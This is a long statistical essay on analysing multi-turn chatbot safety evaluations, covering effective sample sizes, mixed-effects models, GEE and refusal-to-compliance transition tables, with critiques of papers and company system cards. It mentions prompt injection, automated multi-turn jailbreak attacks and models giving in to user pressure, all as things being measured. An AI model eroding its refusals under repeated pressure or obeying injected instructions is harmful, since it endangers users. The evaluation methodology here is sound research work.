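One of Schessl's own examples is also evidence against the claim. A measure based on timestamps had a correlation of 0.018 and failed, while a measure of how far the meaning moved had a correlation of 0.077 and passed. Schessl attributes this to their effective sample sizes, which were 779 and 10,394. But the results differ because of the size of the correlations, since swapping the two sample sizes in the formula changes neither result. A correlation of 0.018 still fails with 10,394 effective turns, with a p-value of about 0.07, and a correlation of 0.077 still passes with only 779, with a p-value of about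 0.03.

### Problems with the formula

The effective sample size for a correlation depends on the autocorrelation of both series, but Schessl's first version used only the measure's autocorrelation. For a running total with an autocorrelation of 0.928, this reduces the 11,639 turns to an effective sample size of 435. If the label had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the formula for two series would give about 4,260. Even if the label's autocorrelation were also 0.928, the formula would give about 870.

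The omission leads to a clear mistake in the paper's appendix. If the labels were assigned at random, the pooled test would find a significant correlation with such a measure 5% of the time, but Schessl puts the rate at about 70%. Random labels have no autocorrelation, so they would correlate significantly with a drifting measure no more often than chance allows. The 70% figure would be right for a test of the measure's mean.

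The formula can also correct too little, because it relies on autocorrelation within conversations and doesn't account for lasting differences between them. Suppose some conversations have both unusual wording and many manipulative replies throughout. The wording and the label will be correlated across the pooled turns, even if there is little autocorrelation within each conversation. This may have happened with the compression measures. Their autocorrelation was so low that the formula barely changed the sample size, so their two findings probably failed the bootstrap instead.

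The revised version accounts for the autocorrelation of both series. Of 65 associations that were significant when pooled, 35 remained significant. The new formula is generally less strict than the old one, yet the share of associations that lost significance did not fall, presumably because the bootstrap rejects most of them.

Schessl also claims that ignoring dependence leads to "inflation, never deflation" of significance. That is too strong, as case A showed. Real conversations can also have negative dependence. Pouw and Holler (2022) found negative lag-1 autocorrelation in the gaps between one speaker finishing and the other starting in telephone calls. A long gap tended to precede a short one, as if the two speakers were compensating. These conversations were between people, and similar measures for chatbots may behave differently, but neighbouring turns are not necessarily alike.

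### A handful of users

The bootstrap treats conversations as independent of one another, but a few people wrote all of them. The revision corrects the number of users from five to four, and one of them accounts for 79.1% of the turns. The data are therefore at least as concentrated as if they came from 1.6 equally active users.

Suppose this person tends to write longer messages when trying to provoke a manipulative reply. Message length would then be associated with manipulation in many conversations, and the association would pass the bootstrap. It would probably also replicate in the 50 held-out conversations, because they come from the same small group. Clustering by user would be right for a conclusion about users in general, but four clusters are far too few for any of the methods described earlier to be reliable.

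For this reason, neither 42% nor 46.2% is an estimate of how many published findings are wrong, and Schessl does not claim that the 42% applies everywhere. The failure rate varies widely, and was only 0% to 5.3% in public collections. One possible reason is conversation length, because the design effect is small when conversations are short. Another is that a large collection can yield associations strong enough to remain significant after almost any correction.

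### What other studies did

Schessl surveyed 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 26 neither corrected for dependence between turns nor reported autocorrelation or effective sample sizes. The other four modeled the order of turns, for example with a network that passes information from one turn to the next. None of the four computed cluster-robust significance for its turn-level tests, so by a strict standard none of the 30 corrected for dependence.

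The 26 papers include a survey of other research, a preprint and an industry report, although the criteria required a paper from a major conference on language processing or AI that reported a statistical test on pooled turns. Five are listed under datasets and dialogue systems, including LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large collections of conversations released mainly for others to study. Several more, such as Crescendo, introduce methods of attacking a model over several turns. Their main result is usually the share of attacks that succeed, with one outcome per conversation or harmful request, so dependence between turns does not affect its error bars in the same way. A paper on the list may therefore have made no correction because its main conclusion did not need one.

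The survey makes it plausible that studies rarely correct for dependence where they need to. Finding out whether this changed any conclusions requires reanalyzing each study's data. *Large Language Model Research Requires Accounting for Correlated Responses*, a 2025 conference poster, did this for a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* that had put the same prompts to a model repeatedly. It found that ignoring the correlation between the answers led to misleading statements about significance and misleading conclusions. This is the same mistake as treating turns as independent, although the dependence here was between repeated answers.

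Some newer work avoids the problem by scoring whole conversations. *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests ways of keeping a chatbot from gradually accepting a user's unsupported beliefs. Nine simulated users each had one 12-turn conversation under each of three conditions: regular reminders to stay grounded, a single safety instruction at the start, and no intervention. Two judge models gave each of the 27 conversations one overall score.

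This produces 27 scores from 324 turns, and comparing two conditions uses only nine differences, one per simulated user. A sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, gives a p-value below 0.05 only if at least eight of the nine differences go the same way. That is a lot to require of a small pilot, but it reflects how much independent evidence the design provides.

### Safety figures from the leading laboratories

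AI companies release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's safety tests and their results. For multi-turn tests, it is especially important to know whether a percentage is of replies or of conversations, and how uncertain it is.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses different units for different tests. The main safety tests use difficult conversations modelled on real use and report the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's policies. This continues the practice in an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, which described the unit as the "completion", meaning a single output of the model. A test can therefore use long conversations but grade only one reply in each. If so, there is no dependence between turns to correct for, though conversations about the same topic may still resemble each other.

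OpenAI measures defence against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, by averaging over individual queries to the model. The defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This average may be a good measure of how often the model resists, but if several queries belong to the same attack, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent queries would.

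The card's multi-turn jailbreak test uses a third unit, a series of up to n attempts by an automated attacker. The attacker talks to the model, adapts to its answers and tries to obtain harmful help. OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. This measure resembles the share of conversations with at least one failure, but it covers the whole series of attempts.

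Such a figure depends heavily on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose that 1% of all attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same independent 1% risk, the model will withstand 50 attempts in a row about 61% of the time:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

Suppose instead that 2% of the harmful requests succeed half the time and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 1%, but all 50 attempts will fail for 98% of the requests. The precision of the result therefore depends mainly on the number of different requests. OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for a separate test with fixed attack prompts, but mentions none in its description of the multi-turn test.

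Anthropic often summarises its multi-turn results in words. For example, it wrote in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model "performed about as well as Mythos 5" in multi-turn tests, with some differences. A claim that two models perform equally well needs an error bar even more than a claim that one is better, because a small test will rarely find a difference. With 100 conversations per model and a true failure rate of 5% for both, the 95% interval for the difference extends about six percentage points in either direction, so a test of that size could easily miss a doubling of the failure rate.

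The unit can also be ambiguous. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic introduced a multi-turn test on election integrity and reported "fewer failed and borderline responses" than for the previous model, Opus 4.8. A "response" could be a single reply or the model's handling of a whole conversation. If it is a single reply, a few bad conversations could account for most of the failures, as in case B.

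Large differences are less sensitive to these details. According to *Section 8*, an outside summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded appropriately 94% of the time in multi-turn tests on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Opus 4.6. Even if each figure came from 50 independent conversations, the margin of error on this 30-point difference would be about 15 points. However, the summary attributes the improvement to updated graders. If different graders scored the two models, part of the difference could come from the change in graders, which the margin of error would not reflect.

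In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model tends to raise concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in a conversation than previous models did. To support a claim about timing, a card would have to report the turn at which each model first raised a concern, not only a rate per reply or per conversation.

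## How do mixed-effects models represent turns within conversations?

A mixed-effects model describes the dependence between turns, whereas a cluster-robust standard error only corrects the uncertainty of an estimate for it. The model is a regression in which some coefficients, the fixed effects, are the same for every conversation, while others, the random effects, vary between conversations. An evaluator can use it to estimate how much conversations differ, which scenarios are the worst, and whether a chatbot deteriorates in some conversations but not in others. It requires more assumptions than a cluster-robust standard error. Most evaluation work that recommends these models applies them to separate questions or whole runs, not to turns.

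### Fixed effects

Suppose an evaluator tests two chatbots, A and B, in many conversations each. Let p_ct be the probability that turn t of conversation c is unsafe. Logistic regression works with the log-odds of this probability, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value:

logit(p_ct) = β₀ + β₁B_c + β₂t

B_c is 1 for chatbot B and 0 for chatbot A, and t counts turns from zero, so β₀ describes chatbot A's first reply. If β₀ is −4.6, the risk of that reply is 1%. If β₁ is 1.1, chatbot B's odds of an unsafe reply are e^1.1 ≈ 3 times those of chatbot A. If β₂ is 0.1, the odds rise by about 10.5% with every turn. In the statistical language R, the formula is

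`unsafe ~ chatbot + turn`

The equation assumes that turns are independent once we know the chatbot and the turn number, and that the log-odds change by the same amount from each turn to the next. Replacing `turn` with `factor(turn)` removes the second assumption by giving each turn number its own coefficient.

### A random intercept for each conversation

The next version adds a deviation u_c that raises or lowers the log-odds of every turn in conversation c:

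logit(p_ct) = β₀ + β₁B_c + β₂t + u_c, with u_c ~ Normal(0, σ²)

`unsafe ~ chatbot + turn + (1 | conversation)`

The model assumes that the conversation deviations, u_c, follow a normal distribution, stay constant throughout a conversation, and are unrelated to the predictors. It also assumes that turns are independent given u_c. Aside from the trend, any two turns in the same conversation are therefore equally similar, no matter how many turns separate them.

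*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how vision-language models give in to pressure from users, reports a variance of 2.745 for a random intercept of this kind, although its intercepts were for test items, each reused under five kinds of pressure. If conversations varied this much and the median conversation had a 1% risk per turn, a conversation one standard deviation above the median would have a 5% risk per turn, and a conversation two standard deviations above would have a 22% risk.

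Logistic regression is equivalent to a hidden continuous score that produces an unsafe label whenever it exceeds zero. The noise in this score has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, so the intraclass correlation on the hidden scale is

σ²/(σ² + 3.29) = 2.745/6.035 ≈ 0.45.

The design effect uses the intraclass correlation between the observed yes-or-no labels, not the hidden-scale one. The correlation between labels is smaller, as Mandujano Reyes notes, and much smaller when failures are rare. In the example above, averaging over the bell curve gives 0.13, so the design effect for ten turns is 2.2. Using the hidden-scale correlation would wrongly give 5.1.

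This model can't represent cases A and B. In case A, where no conversation had more than one unsafe turn, the correlation within conversations was negative. A variance can't be negative, so the software estimates σ² as zero and returns the naive standard error. In case B, every conversation was either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so the estimate of σ² grows without limit.

### Partial pooling

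A mixed model also produces an estimate for each conversation, which borrows information from all the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling. The arithmetic is simplest if the conversations' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution. With an overall rate of 5% and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the estimate is the rate we would get by adding nine imaginary turns, 5% of them unsafe, to each conversation. (The nine comes from (1 − ρ)/ρ.)

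| Unsafe turns | Conversation's own rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 13.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 18.2% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 26.2% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 2.4% |

The two-turn conversation has the highest raw unsafe rate, but a single unsafe reply is weak evidence, and after pooling the fifty-turn conversation ranks as the worst. The logistic model also pulls each conversation's estimate towards the overall rate, but it does so on the log-odds scale, where there is no such simple formula. The pull is stronger when conversations differ less from one another. Partial pooling is probably more useful for scenarios than for conversations, because a developer can look for the cause of a bad scenario and retest it.

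### Random slopes

A random intercept lets conversations start at different levels of risk but makes them all change at the same rate. A random slope v_c removes this restriction:

logit(p_ct) = β₀ + β₁B_c + (β₂ + v_c)t + u_c

`unsafe ~ chatbot + turn + (1 + turn | conversation)`

The intercepts and slopes follow a joint bell curve, so conversations that start badly may also deteriorate faster. β₂ is now the average slope.

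Leaving out the random slopes makes the standard error of β₂ too small, so the test produces too many false positives. Suppose a continuous risk score has no average trend, but individual conversations drift up or down, and the standard deviation of their slopes per turn is a tenth of that of the random noise in a single score. With ten turns per conversation, the trend in a random-intercept model will be significant about 13% of the time instead of 5%. With forty turns, this rises to about 68%. Collecting more conversations does not help, because the standard error is too small by the same factor regardless of their number. Longer conversations make the error worse, because the model treats every extra turn as more evidence about one shared slope.

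The same problem arises when the effect of a treatment varies between cases. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave language models 61 medical cases, with 20 samples per case in each condition. In one condition, the prompt included a clinician's notes that left out the correct diagnosis. The regressions had a random intercept for each case but no random slope for the effect of the notes, although the paper describes effects that varied by case.

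The notes lowered the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's lists that included the correct diagnosis by 3.2 percentage points (p = 0.013). This drop would be significant at the 5% level in a paired test on the 61 case averages only if its standard deviation across cases were below about 12.5 points. GPT-4o's drop of 29.8 points would be significant in the same test however much it varied across cases.

### Scenarios and simulated users

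If several simulated users each play through the same scenarios, the two groupings are crossed, and the model needs a deviation for each:

logit(p_ct) = β₀ + β₁B_c + β₂t + u_c + s_j + w_k

`unsafe ~ chatbot + turn + (1 | conversation) + (1 | scenario) + (1 | sim_user)`

Here s_j is the deviation for scenario j and w_k is the deviation for simulated user k. These deviations are added together, so a difficult scenario is assumed to be equally difficult for every simulated user and both chatbots. Adding `(1 | scenario:sim_user)` allows for unusually risky combinations of scenario and simulated user, and `(1 + chatbot | scenario)` allows the gap between the chatbots to vary by scenario.

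*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses crossed effects of this kind to study medical sycophancy, in which a language model gives in to a user's mistaken view. Its mixed-effects model has one random intercept per medical question and one per language model.

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, modelled individual turns. They simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns between six chatbots and 30 invented personas whose distress grew over the conversation. In half of the design, the persona also held a delusion, such as the belief that the chatbot was conscious. A judge model scored each turn, including whether the chatbot urged the user to seek help. The main formula was

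`outcome ~ distress_phase * context + trajectory + model + (1 | persona) + (1 | conv)`

where `context` means with or without the delusion, `trajectory` is the pace at which distress grew, and `*` lets the effect of the delusion differ by phase. The random intercepts account for lasting differences between conversations and personas, which most turn-level studies ignore.

The fixed effects are more doubtful, because the formula assumes that a delusion affects all six chatbots equally. The published odds ratios imply that, in the most severe phase, a delusion multiplied the odds of urging help by about 0.63 (1.62 × 0.39). But Aquilina and colleagues also compared matched conversations directly, and there the chatbots differed greatly:

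| Chatbot | Urged help, distress only | Urged help, with delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29% | 6% |

A single odds ratio of 0.63 describes none of the first three. The effect also seems to vary between personas. In the most severe phase of a delusion, Llama 3.1 8B urged the persona to get help in 71% of turns when the persona was emotionally dependent on it, but in only 32% when the persona believed the model was conscious. A random slope, `(1 + context | persona)`, would account for this variation and probably widen the intervals. The matched comparisons show, even without the regression, that delusions suppress help from OLMo and Qwen.

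When several language models are tested on the same material, the regression also needs an effect for that material. Mandujano Reyes demonstrated this with six language models that answered the same 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. With a random intercept for subject only, the standard error of the difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding an intercept for each question within its subject reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from a paired test. Without the question effect, the regression treats question difficulty, which all six models share, as separate noise in each model's score.

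Mandujano Reyes recommends the same structure for multi-turn conversations, but what counts as the "question" depends on whether the user's messages are scripted or simulated. With a fixed script, every chatbot receives the same message at, say, turn 4 of a scenario, and the matching term is `(1 | scenario:turn)`. With a simulated user, the messages diverge after the first reply, so turn 4 is not the same test for each chatbot. The chatbots share only the scenario and perhaps the opening message.

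### Dependence between neighbouring turns

None of these effects makes neighbouring turns more alike than distant ones, except through slopes. One way to add this is an autoregressive term, a deviation that carries over from turn to turn but fades:

logit(p_ct) = β₀ + β₁B_c + β₂t + u_c + e_ct, with e_ct = φe_c,t−1 + noise

In the R package glmmTMB, the extra term is `ar1(0 + factor(turn) | conversation)`. It suits a conversation that becomes tense for several turns and then recovers. Schessl cites a precedent from psychotherapy research, where Tasca and Gallop argued in 2009 for such terms because a patient's successive sessions resemble each other. But with only ten yes-or-no labels per conversation, it is hard to distinguish a turn effect e_ct that fades slowly from a constant conversation effect u_c, and the software may not produce stable estimates.

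The alternative is to use the previous label as a predictor:

logit(p_ct) = β₀ + β₁B_c + β₂t + γY_c,t−1 + u_c

`unsafe ~ chatbot + turn + previous_unsafe + (1 | conversation)`

With γ = 0.7, an unsafe turn doubles the odds that the next one is unsafe. The equation assumes that the previous label contains everything relevant about the recent past. The first turn has no predecessor, so the analyst must either exclude it or model it with a separate equation.

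The lagged label also changes the meaning of β₁, which now compares the two chatbots after the same previous label. If chatbot B is often unsafe at turn 5 because it was already unsafe at turn 4, part of its excess risk moves from β₁ to γ, and B looks better than it is overall. A lagged model is therefore a poor choice for an overall comparison of chatbots. It also needs care as a description of conversations, because γ can reflect lasting differences between conversations as well as a causal effect.

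*Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports a lagged model without the conversation effect u_c. It predicts whether a user's next message is "constructive" from the user's previous state and the kind of support in the chatbot's reply. The standard errors are clustered by conversation, so they allow for dependence between turns in the same conversation. But some users are presumably constructive throughout, and without u_c this tendency can inflate the coefficient of the user's previous state.

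### Two odds ratios for the same data

The coefficients of a mixed logistic model are conditional: they compare turns from conversations with the same random effects. They differ from the population-average effect, which compares rates over all conversations, even when the model is entirely correct. Suppose half of all conversations are calm and half are heated, and chatbot B has three times the odds of chatbot A in both:

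| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm conversations | 1% | 2.9% | 3.0 |
| Heated conversations | 50% | 75% | 3.0 |
| All conversations | 25.5% | 39.0% | 1.9 |

The odds ratio is 3.0 within each type of conversation but 1.9 overall. This gap is not a bias, since both chatbots have the same mix of conversations. Odds are not a linear function of probability, so the overall odds ratio isn't an average of the odds ratios within the groups. Differences in risk do average, so 1.9 percentage points in calm conversations and 25 in heated ones give 13.5 overall.

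For a model with normally distributed intercepts, a common approximation converts the conditional coefficient into the population-average one:

β_population ≈ β_conditional/√(1 + 0.346σ²)

With σ² = 2.745 the divisor is 1.40, so a conditional odds ratio of 3 becomes about 2.2. The approximation is inaccurate when failures are rare. A more reliable method is to draw many values of u_c from the fitted bell curve, calculate each chatbot's risk at every value, and average the risks for each chatbot. If the middle conversation has a 1% risk with chatbot A, the averages are 3.1% for A and 7.5% for B, an odds ratio of 2.5.

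A common mistake is to set u_c to zero and report the result, 1%, as the overall rate of unsafe replies. That figure is the risk in the median conversation. The rate over all conversations, which is the one to use for estimating how many replies will be unsafe, is 3.1% because a minority of conversations are much riskier.

### Generalized estimating equations

An evaluator who only wants the population-average effect can estimate it directly with generalized estimating equations (GEE). The analyst specifies how the average risk depends on the predictors and supplies a "working" guess at the correlation between turns, for example that all pairs are equally correlated. The method uses this guess to weight the turns and then calculates cluster-robust standard errors. In the R package geepack, a call looks like this:

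`geeglm(unsafe ~ chatbot + turn, id = conversation, family = binomial, corstr = "exchangeable")`

GEE estimates remain consistent even if the guessed correlation between turns is wrong, as *Generalized Fitted Q-Iteration with Clustered Data* (2025) explains, and a good guess makes them more precise. If the guess is that turns are independent, GEE reduces to ordinary logistic regression with cluster-robust errors. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), a study of code generation, used this version because the fit with equal correlations failed to converge on its 87,552 yes-or-no outcomes from 304 queries. At most, assuming independence made the estimates somewhat less precise.

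Independence is also the safer working correlation when a predictor depends on earlier replies, as a user's latest message usually does. With any other choice, the equations combine the predictors at one turn with the errors at other turns, which can bias the coefficients if earlier errors influenced those predictors.

GEE is a better choice than a mixed-effects model when the question concerns overall rates, there are many independent conversations, and estimates for individual scenarios aren't needed. It doesn't require normally distributed random effects or a correct model of how turns depend on each other. However, standard GEE software accepts only one grouping variable, which makes it awkward to use when scenarios are crossed with simulated users. With few clusters, its standard errors have the same weaknesses as other cluster-robust standard errors.

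### Where these models break down

**Near-zero event rates.** If chatbot A has no unsafe turns, its best-fitting log-odds of an unsafe turn are minus infinity, a problem called separation. The software either stops at some large negative number with a very large standard error or reports that it has not converged. Aquilina and colleagues had this problem because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 never enabled harm in the baseline condition, and hardly any chatbot confirmed a delusion in conversations without one. Some of their models with extra controls did not converge, and they marked several standard errors as unreliable.

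A prior distribution that makes extreme coefficients unlikely keeps the estimates finite, but the result depends on the prior. A count of failed conversations with a Wilson interval is often more informative. Discarding failed fits is riskier, because if they occur mostly where a behaviour is absent or rare, the remaining results overstate how common it is. *Not What, But How* (2026), which applied GEE to three models' answers to the same posts, dropped every fit with an undefined estimate.

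A mixed-effects model estimates the variance between simulated users imprecisely when there are only a few of them. With four users, even if their deviations were observed without error, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. With 30, it would run from 0.80 to 1.34 times the estimate. With few users, the estimate is also often exactly zero, which software reports as a "singular fit". Mandujano Reyes got this result in simulated data that did contain clustering, and the model silently became an ordinary regression. With a handful of simulated users, it is more honest to give each a fixed coefficient and limit the conclusion to those users.

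Suppose half of all conversations have a 2% risk of failure per turn, the other half have a 20% risk, and every conversation ends at its first failure. The failure rate falls from 11% at the first turn to 4.5% at the tenth because most of the risky conversations have ended by then, even though the risk within each conversation is constant. GEE would estimate this decline, which correctly describes the conversations still running at each turn but not any single conversation. A mixed model can in principle recover the constant risk, because it can handle endings that depend on labels already in the data. But no conversation here has more than one failure, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution of the random effects. If users leave because of annoyance that the labels do not capture, neither method is reliable.

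Rules about which trials enter a later stage have a similar effect. *Why LLMs Give In* excludes multi-turn trials in which the model's first answer was wrong but keeps such questions in the single-turn trials. The multi-turn results therefore cover questions that were easier for the models. Lopez and colleagues tested whether models would abandon a correct diagnosis under pressure, using only runs in which the model had first chosen correctly. The share of such runs ranged from 38.1% to 68.0% across models, so a weaker model may be tested mainly on easy cases. This problem affects rankings of models but not comparisons between conditions within one model.

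### What current evaluation work recommends

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixed logistic models for benchmarks. The report, NIST AI 800-3 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Choosing between them resembles choosing between clustering by conversation and clustering by opening disclosure. In data from 22 language models on three benchmarks, mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but required more assumptions.

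The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, gives the example of two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. Results on the task about simple tables varied more from question to question than results on the task of judging whether arguments are logically valid, but were more consistent when models repeated a question.

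The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, favours a Bayesian version of these models. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) place prior distributions on all coefficients and variances, and argue that partial pooling gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average across questions would be about 78% because most of them test reasoning, while their overall estimate lay midway between the two domain scores. Giving each domain equal weight in this way is a choice about what to measure more than a gain in accuracy.

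*HiBayES* uses a prior in its examples that needs caution when applied to turns. The prior puts 95% of its weight on standard deviations between domains below 0.2 in log-odds. The coding and reasoning scores differ by 1.8 on that scale, but the thousands of answers were enough to override the prior. In conversations with few turns, the same prior would hold the intraclass correlation on the latent log-odds scale to about 0.01, which amounts to assuming almost no dependence between turns.

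The rule that two language models perform equally well if one's interval lies entirely inside the other's can be wrong. A model tested on only ten questions has a very wide interval, which could easily contain that of a much better or worse model. Calculating an interval for the difference in performance between the two models avoids this mistake.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used crossed random effects to ask when a leaderboard ranks AI agents reliably. An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked. It was 0.935 to 0.994 for complete agents, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying language models, because some models did better with one scaffold and some with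 another. For a ranking of language models on one benchmark, the formula is

reliability = σ²_M/(σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + 3.29/(n_i n_a))

Here σ²_M is the variance between language models, σ²_IM is the variance in how well particular models suit particular tasks, and σ²_MA is the variance in how well they suit particular scaffolds. The benchmark has n_i tasks and n_a scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks only the terms that contain n_i. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. On the least reliable benchmark, they would have raised it only from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are rough, since each of the nine main benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

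Of the works discussed here, few model turns:

| Work | One observation is | Effects for | Models turns? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller and colleagues | an answer to a question | questions | no |
| Luettgau and colleagues | an answer to a question | language models, domains, subdomains | no |
| Mandujano Reyes | an answer to a question | questions within subjects | no |
| Hardy and colleagues | a pass or fail on a whole task | language models, scaffolds, tasks, benchmarks | no |
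| Lopez and colleagues | the outcome of one run | medical cases | no |
| *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* | a user's next message | none for conversations (clustered errors) | yes, with a lag |
| Aquilina and colleagues | a turn | conversations and personas | yes, without slopes or a lag |

The result on scaffolds probably also applies to simulated users. In the tests by Liao and colleagues, the share of unsafe conversations depended heavily on the simulated user. If the chatbots' relative performance also depends on the simulated user, a ranking based on only one simulated user has an error that adding scenarios or turns cannot reduce.

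## What can transition tables between speech acts show?

The regressions above mostly predict a yes-or-no label for each turn. But replies come in more than two kinds, and an evaluator may want to know which kind tends to follow which, for example whether a model that hedges usually goes on to comply. A transition table counts how often each of these sequences occurs. The counts are easy to misread because they can form strong patterns even when no turn has influenced the next.

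A speech act is what someone does by saying something, such as making a request, refusing one or conceding a point. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) sorts the messages of debating language models into five types. Assertives state that something is true, directives try to get the other party to do something, and commissives promise a future action. Expressives convey a feeling, as thanks and apologies do, and declarations change an official state of affairs, as a court ruling does.

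Safety evaluations usually need narrower categories, and the results depend on how researchers define them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) defined hedging as tentative wording and found none in the refusals of 16 models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out some alternative to the request in 67% of its refusals, and these might count as partial answers under a different scheme.

### From counts to probabilities

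Suppose an evaluator runs 200 conversations of ten turns, and a judge labels each reply as a refusal, a hedge (a partial or evasive answer) or compliance. Each conversation has nine steps from one reply to the next, which gives 1,800 steps in total:

| Current reply | Next: refuse | Next: hedge | Next: comply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 800 (80%) | 150 (15%) | 50 (5%) | 1,000 |
| Hedge | 120 (30%) | 160 (40%) | 120 (30%) | 400 |
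| Comply | 40 (10%) | 80 (20%) | 280 (70%) | 400 |

Each percentage is a count divided by its row total. The counts exclude the step from the last reply of one conversation to the first reply of the next.

The percentages describe the data whatever process produced them. To derive anything further, analysts usually treat the sequence as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends on the current state but not on earlier ones. They normally also assume that the probabilities are the same at every turn and in every conversation. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

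### What the matrix implies

A run of refusals continues with probability 0.8 at each step, so its expected length is 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 turns. The same formula gives 1.7 turns for hedging and 3.3 for compliance. Runs in the data will be shorter on average, because the end of the conversation cuts some off.

The long-run distribution is the set of shares that one more step leaves unchanged. Write R, H and C for the shares of refusals, hedges and compliance. They must add up to 1 and satisfy

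R = 0.80R + 0.30H + 0.10C

H = 0.15R + 0.40H + 0.20C

C = 0.05R + 0.30H + 0.70C.

The solution is 48% refusals, 22% hedges and 30% compliance. A conversation that starts with a refusal approaches these shares quickly. The chance of compliance rises from 5% at turn 2 to 21% at turn 5 and 29% at turn 10.

The chance that the model has complied at least once is much higher. To find it, treat compliance as an absorbing state, meaning one that the conversation never leaves. After a refusal at turn 1, the chance of at least one compliance by turn 10 is 61%. Let m_R and m_H be the expected number of further turns until the first compliance, starting from a refusal or a hedge. Then

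m_R = 1 + 0.80m_R + 0.15m_H and m_H = 1 + 0.30m_R + 0.40m_H,

which gives 10 turns after a refusal and 6.7 after a hedge.

If the conversation could go on forever, the model would be certain to comply eventually. The chance of *ever* complying is more informative when the conversation can also end another way. Suppose the user gives up with probability 20% after every refusal or hedge. The chances h_R and h_H of ever reaching compliance then satisfy

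h_R = 0.8(0.80h_R + 0.15h_H + 0.05) and h_H = 0.8(0.30h_R + 0.40h_H + 0.30).

The extrapolated figures are 26% after a refusal and 44% after a hedge. Their accuracy depends on the chain's assumptions. The cluster bootstrap can give intervals for them.

### Is one step of memory enough?

Suppose a hedge leads to compliance 20% of the time after a refusal, but 50% of the time after compliance. The table's single figure of 30% then hides the difference between a model that is moving from refusal towards compliance and one that has already complied and is now hedging. A second-order chain would separate these cases by using one row for each pair of preceding replies, so it would have nine rows instead of three.

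A likelihood-ratio test compares the observed counts n with the counts e that the simpler model predicts:

G² = 2 Σ n ln(n/e).

Under the hypothesis that the current reply makes no difference to the next, the expected count e is the row total times the column total, divided by 1,800. The invented data give G² = 909, far above the 5% threshold of 9.5. To test first-order against second-order memory, the analyst counts sequences of three replies and uses a threshold of 21.0. To check whether the probabilities stay constant, the analyst can compare a table of the early turns with a table of the late turns, using a threshold of 12.6.

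The thresholds assume that every conversation follows the same matrix. If some conversations are more dangerous than others, older replies help to show which kind a conversation is, so the test will detect a longer memory even if no reply affects any other.

A good fit to the average conversation is weaker evidence than it looks. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) models conversations that begin in disagreement and may move to agreement. If a is the chance of moving to agreement and b the chance of moving back, the share of conversations in agreement after t steps is

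p_t = a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ].

This curve closely followed the observed share. But the share in agreement at turn t + 1 equals (1 − b_t)p_t + a_t(1 − p_t), whatever memory the conversations have. Here p_t is the share in agreement at turn t, and a_t and b_t are the average rates of switching into and out of agreement. If those average rates are constant, the curve must fit. The close fit therefore supports constant average rates, which are useful for forecasting the average, but it cannot establish that individual conversations have a one-step memory.

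*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) also uses chains with two states, in which a model either shows a problem (hallucination, refusal or sycophancy) or does not. It adds the probabilities of staying in each state. The sum is 1 if the current state doesn't affect the next one, and the study treats a higher sum as carryover from earlier turns. Pooling conversations with different risks also raises the sum. In the earlier example of holiday and self-harm conversations, it was 1.05 even though no reply influenced another.

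### Do the rates stay constant over a conversation?

Ko and Geiping had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model assigned to each side. Another model judged how much of each message belonged to each type of speech act. The table compares the average shares in turns 1–3 with those in turns 18–20:

| Model | Assertive, early | Assertive, late | Expressive, early | Expressive, late |
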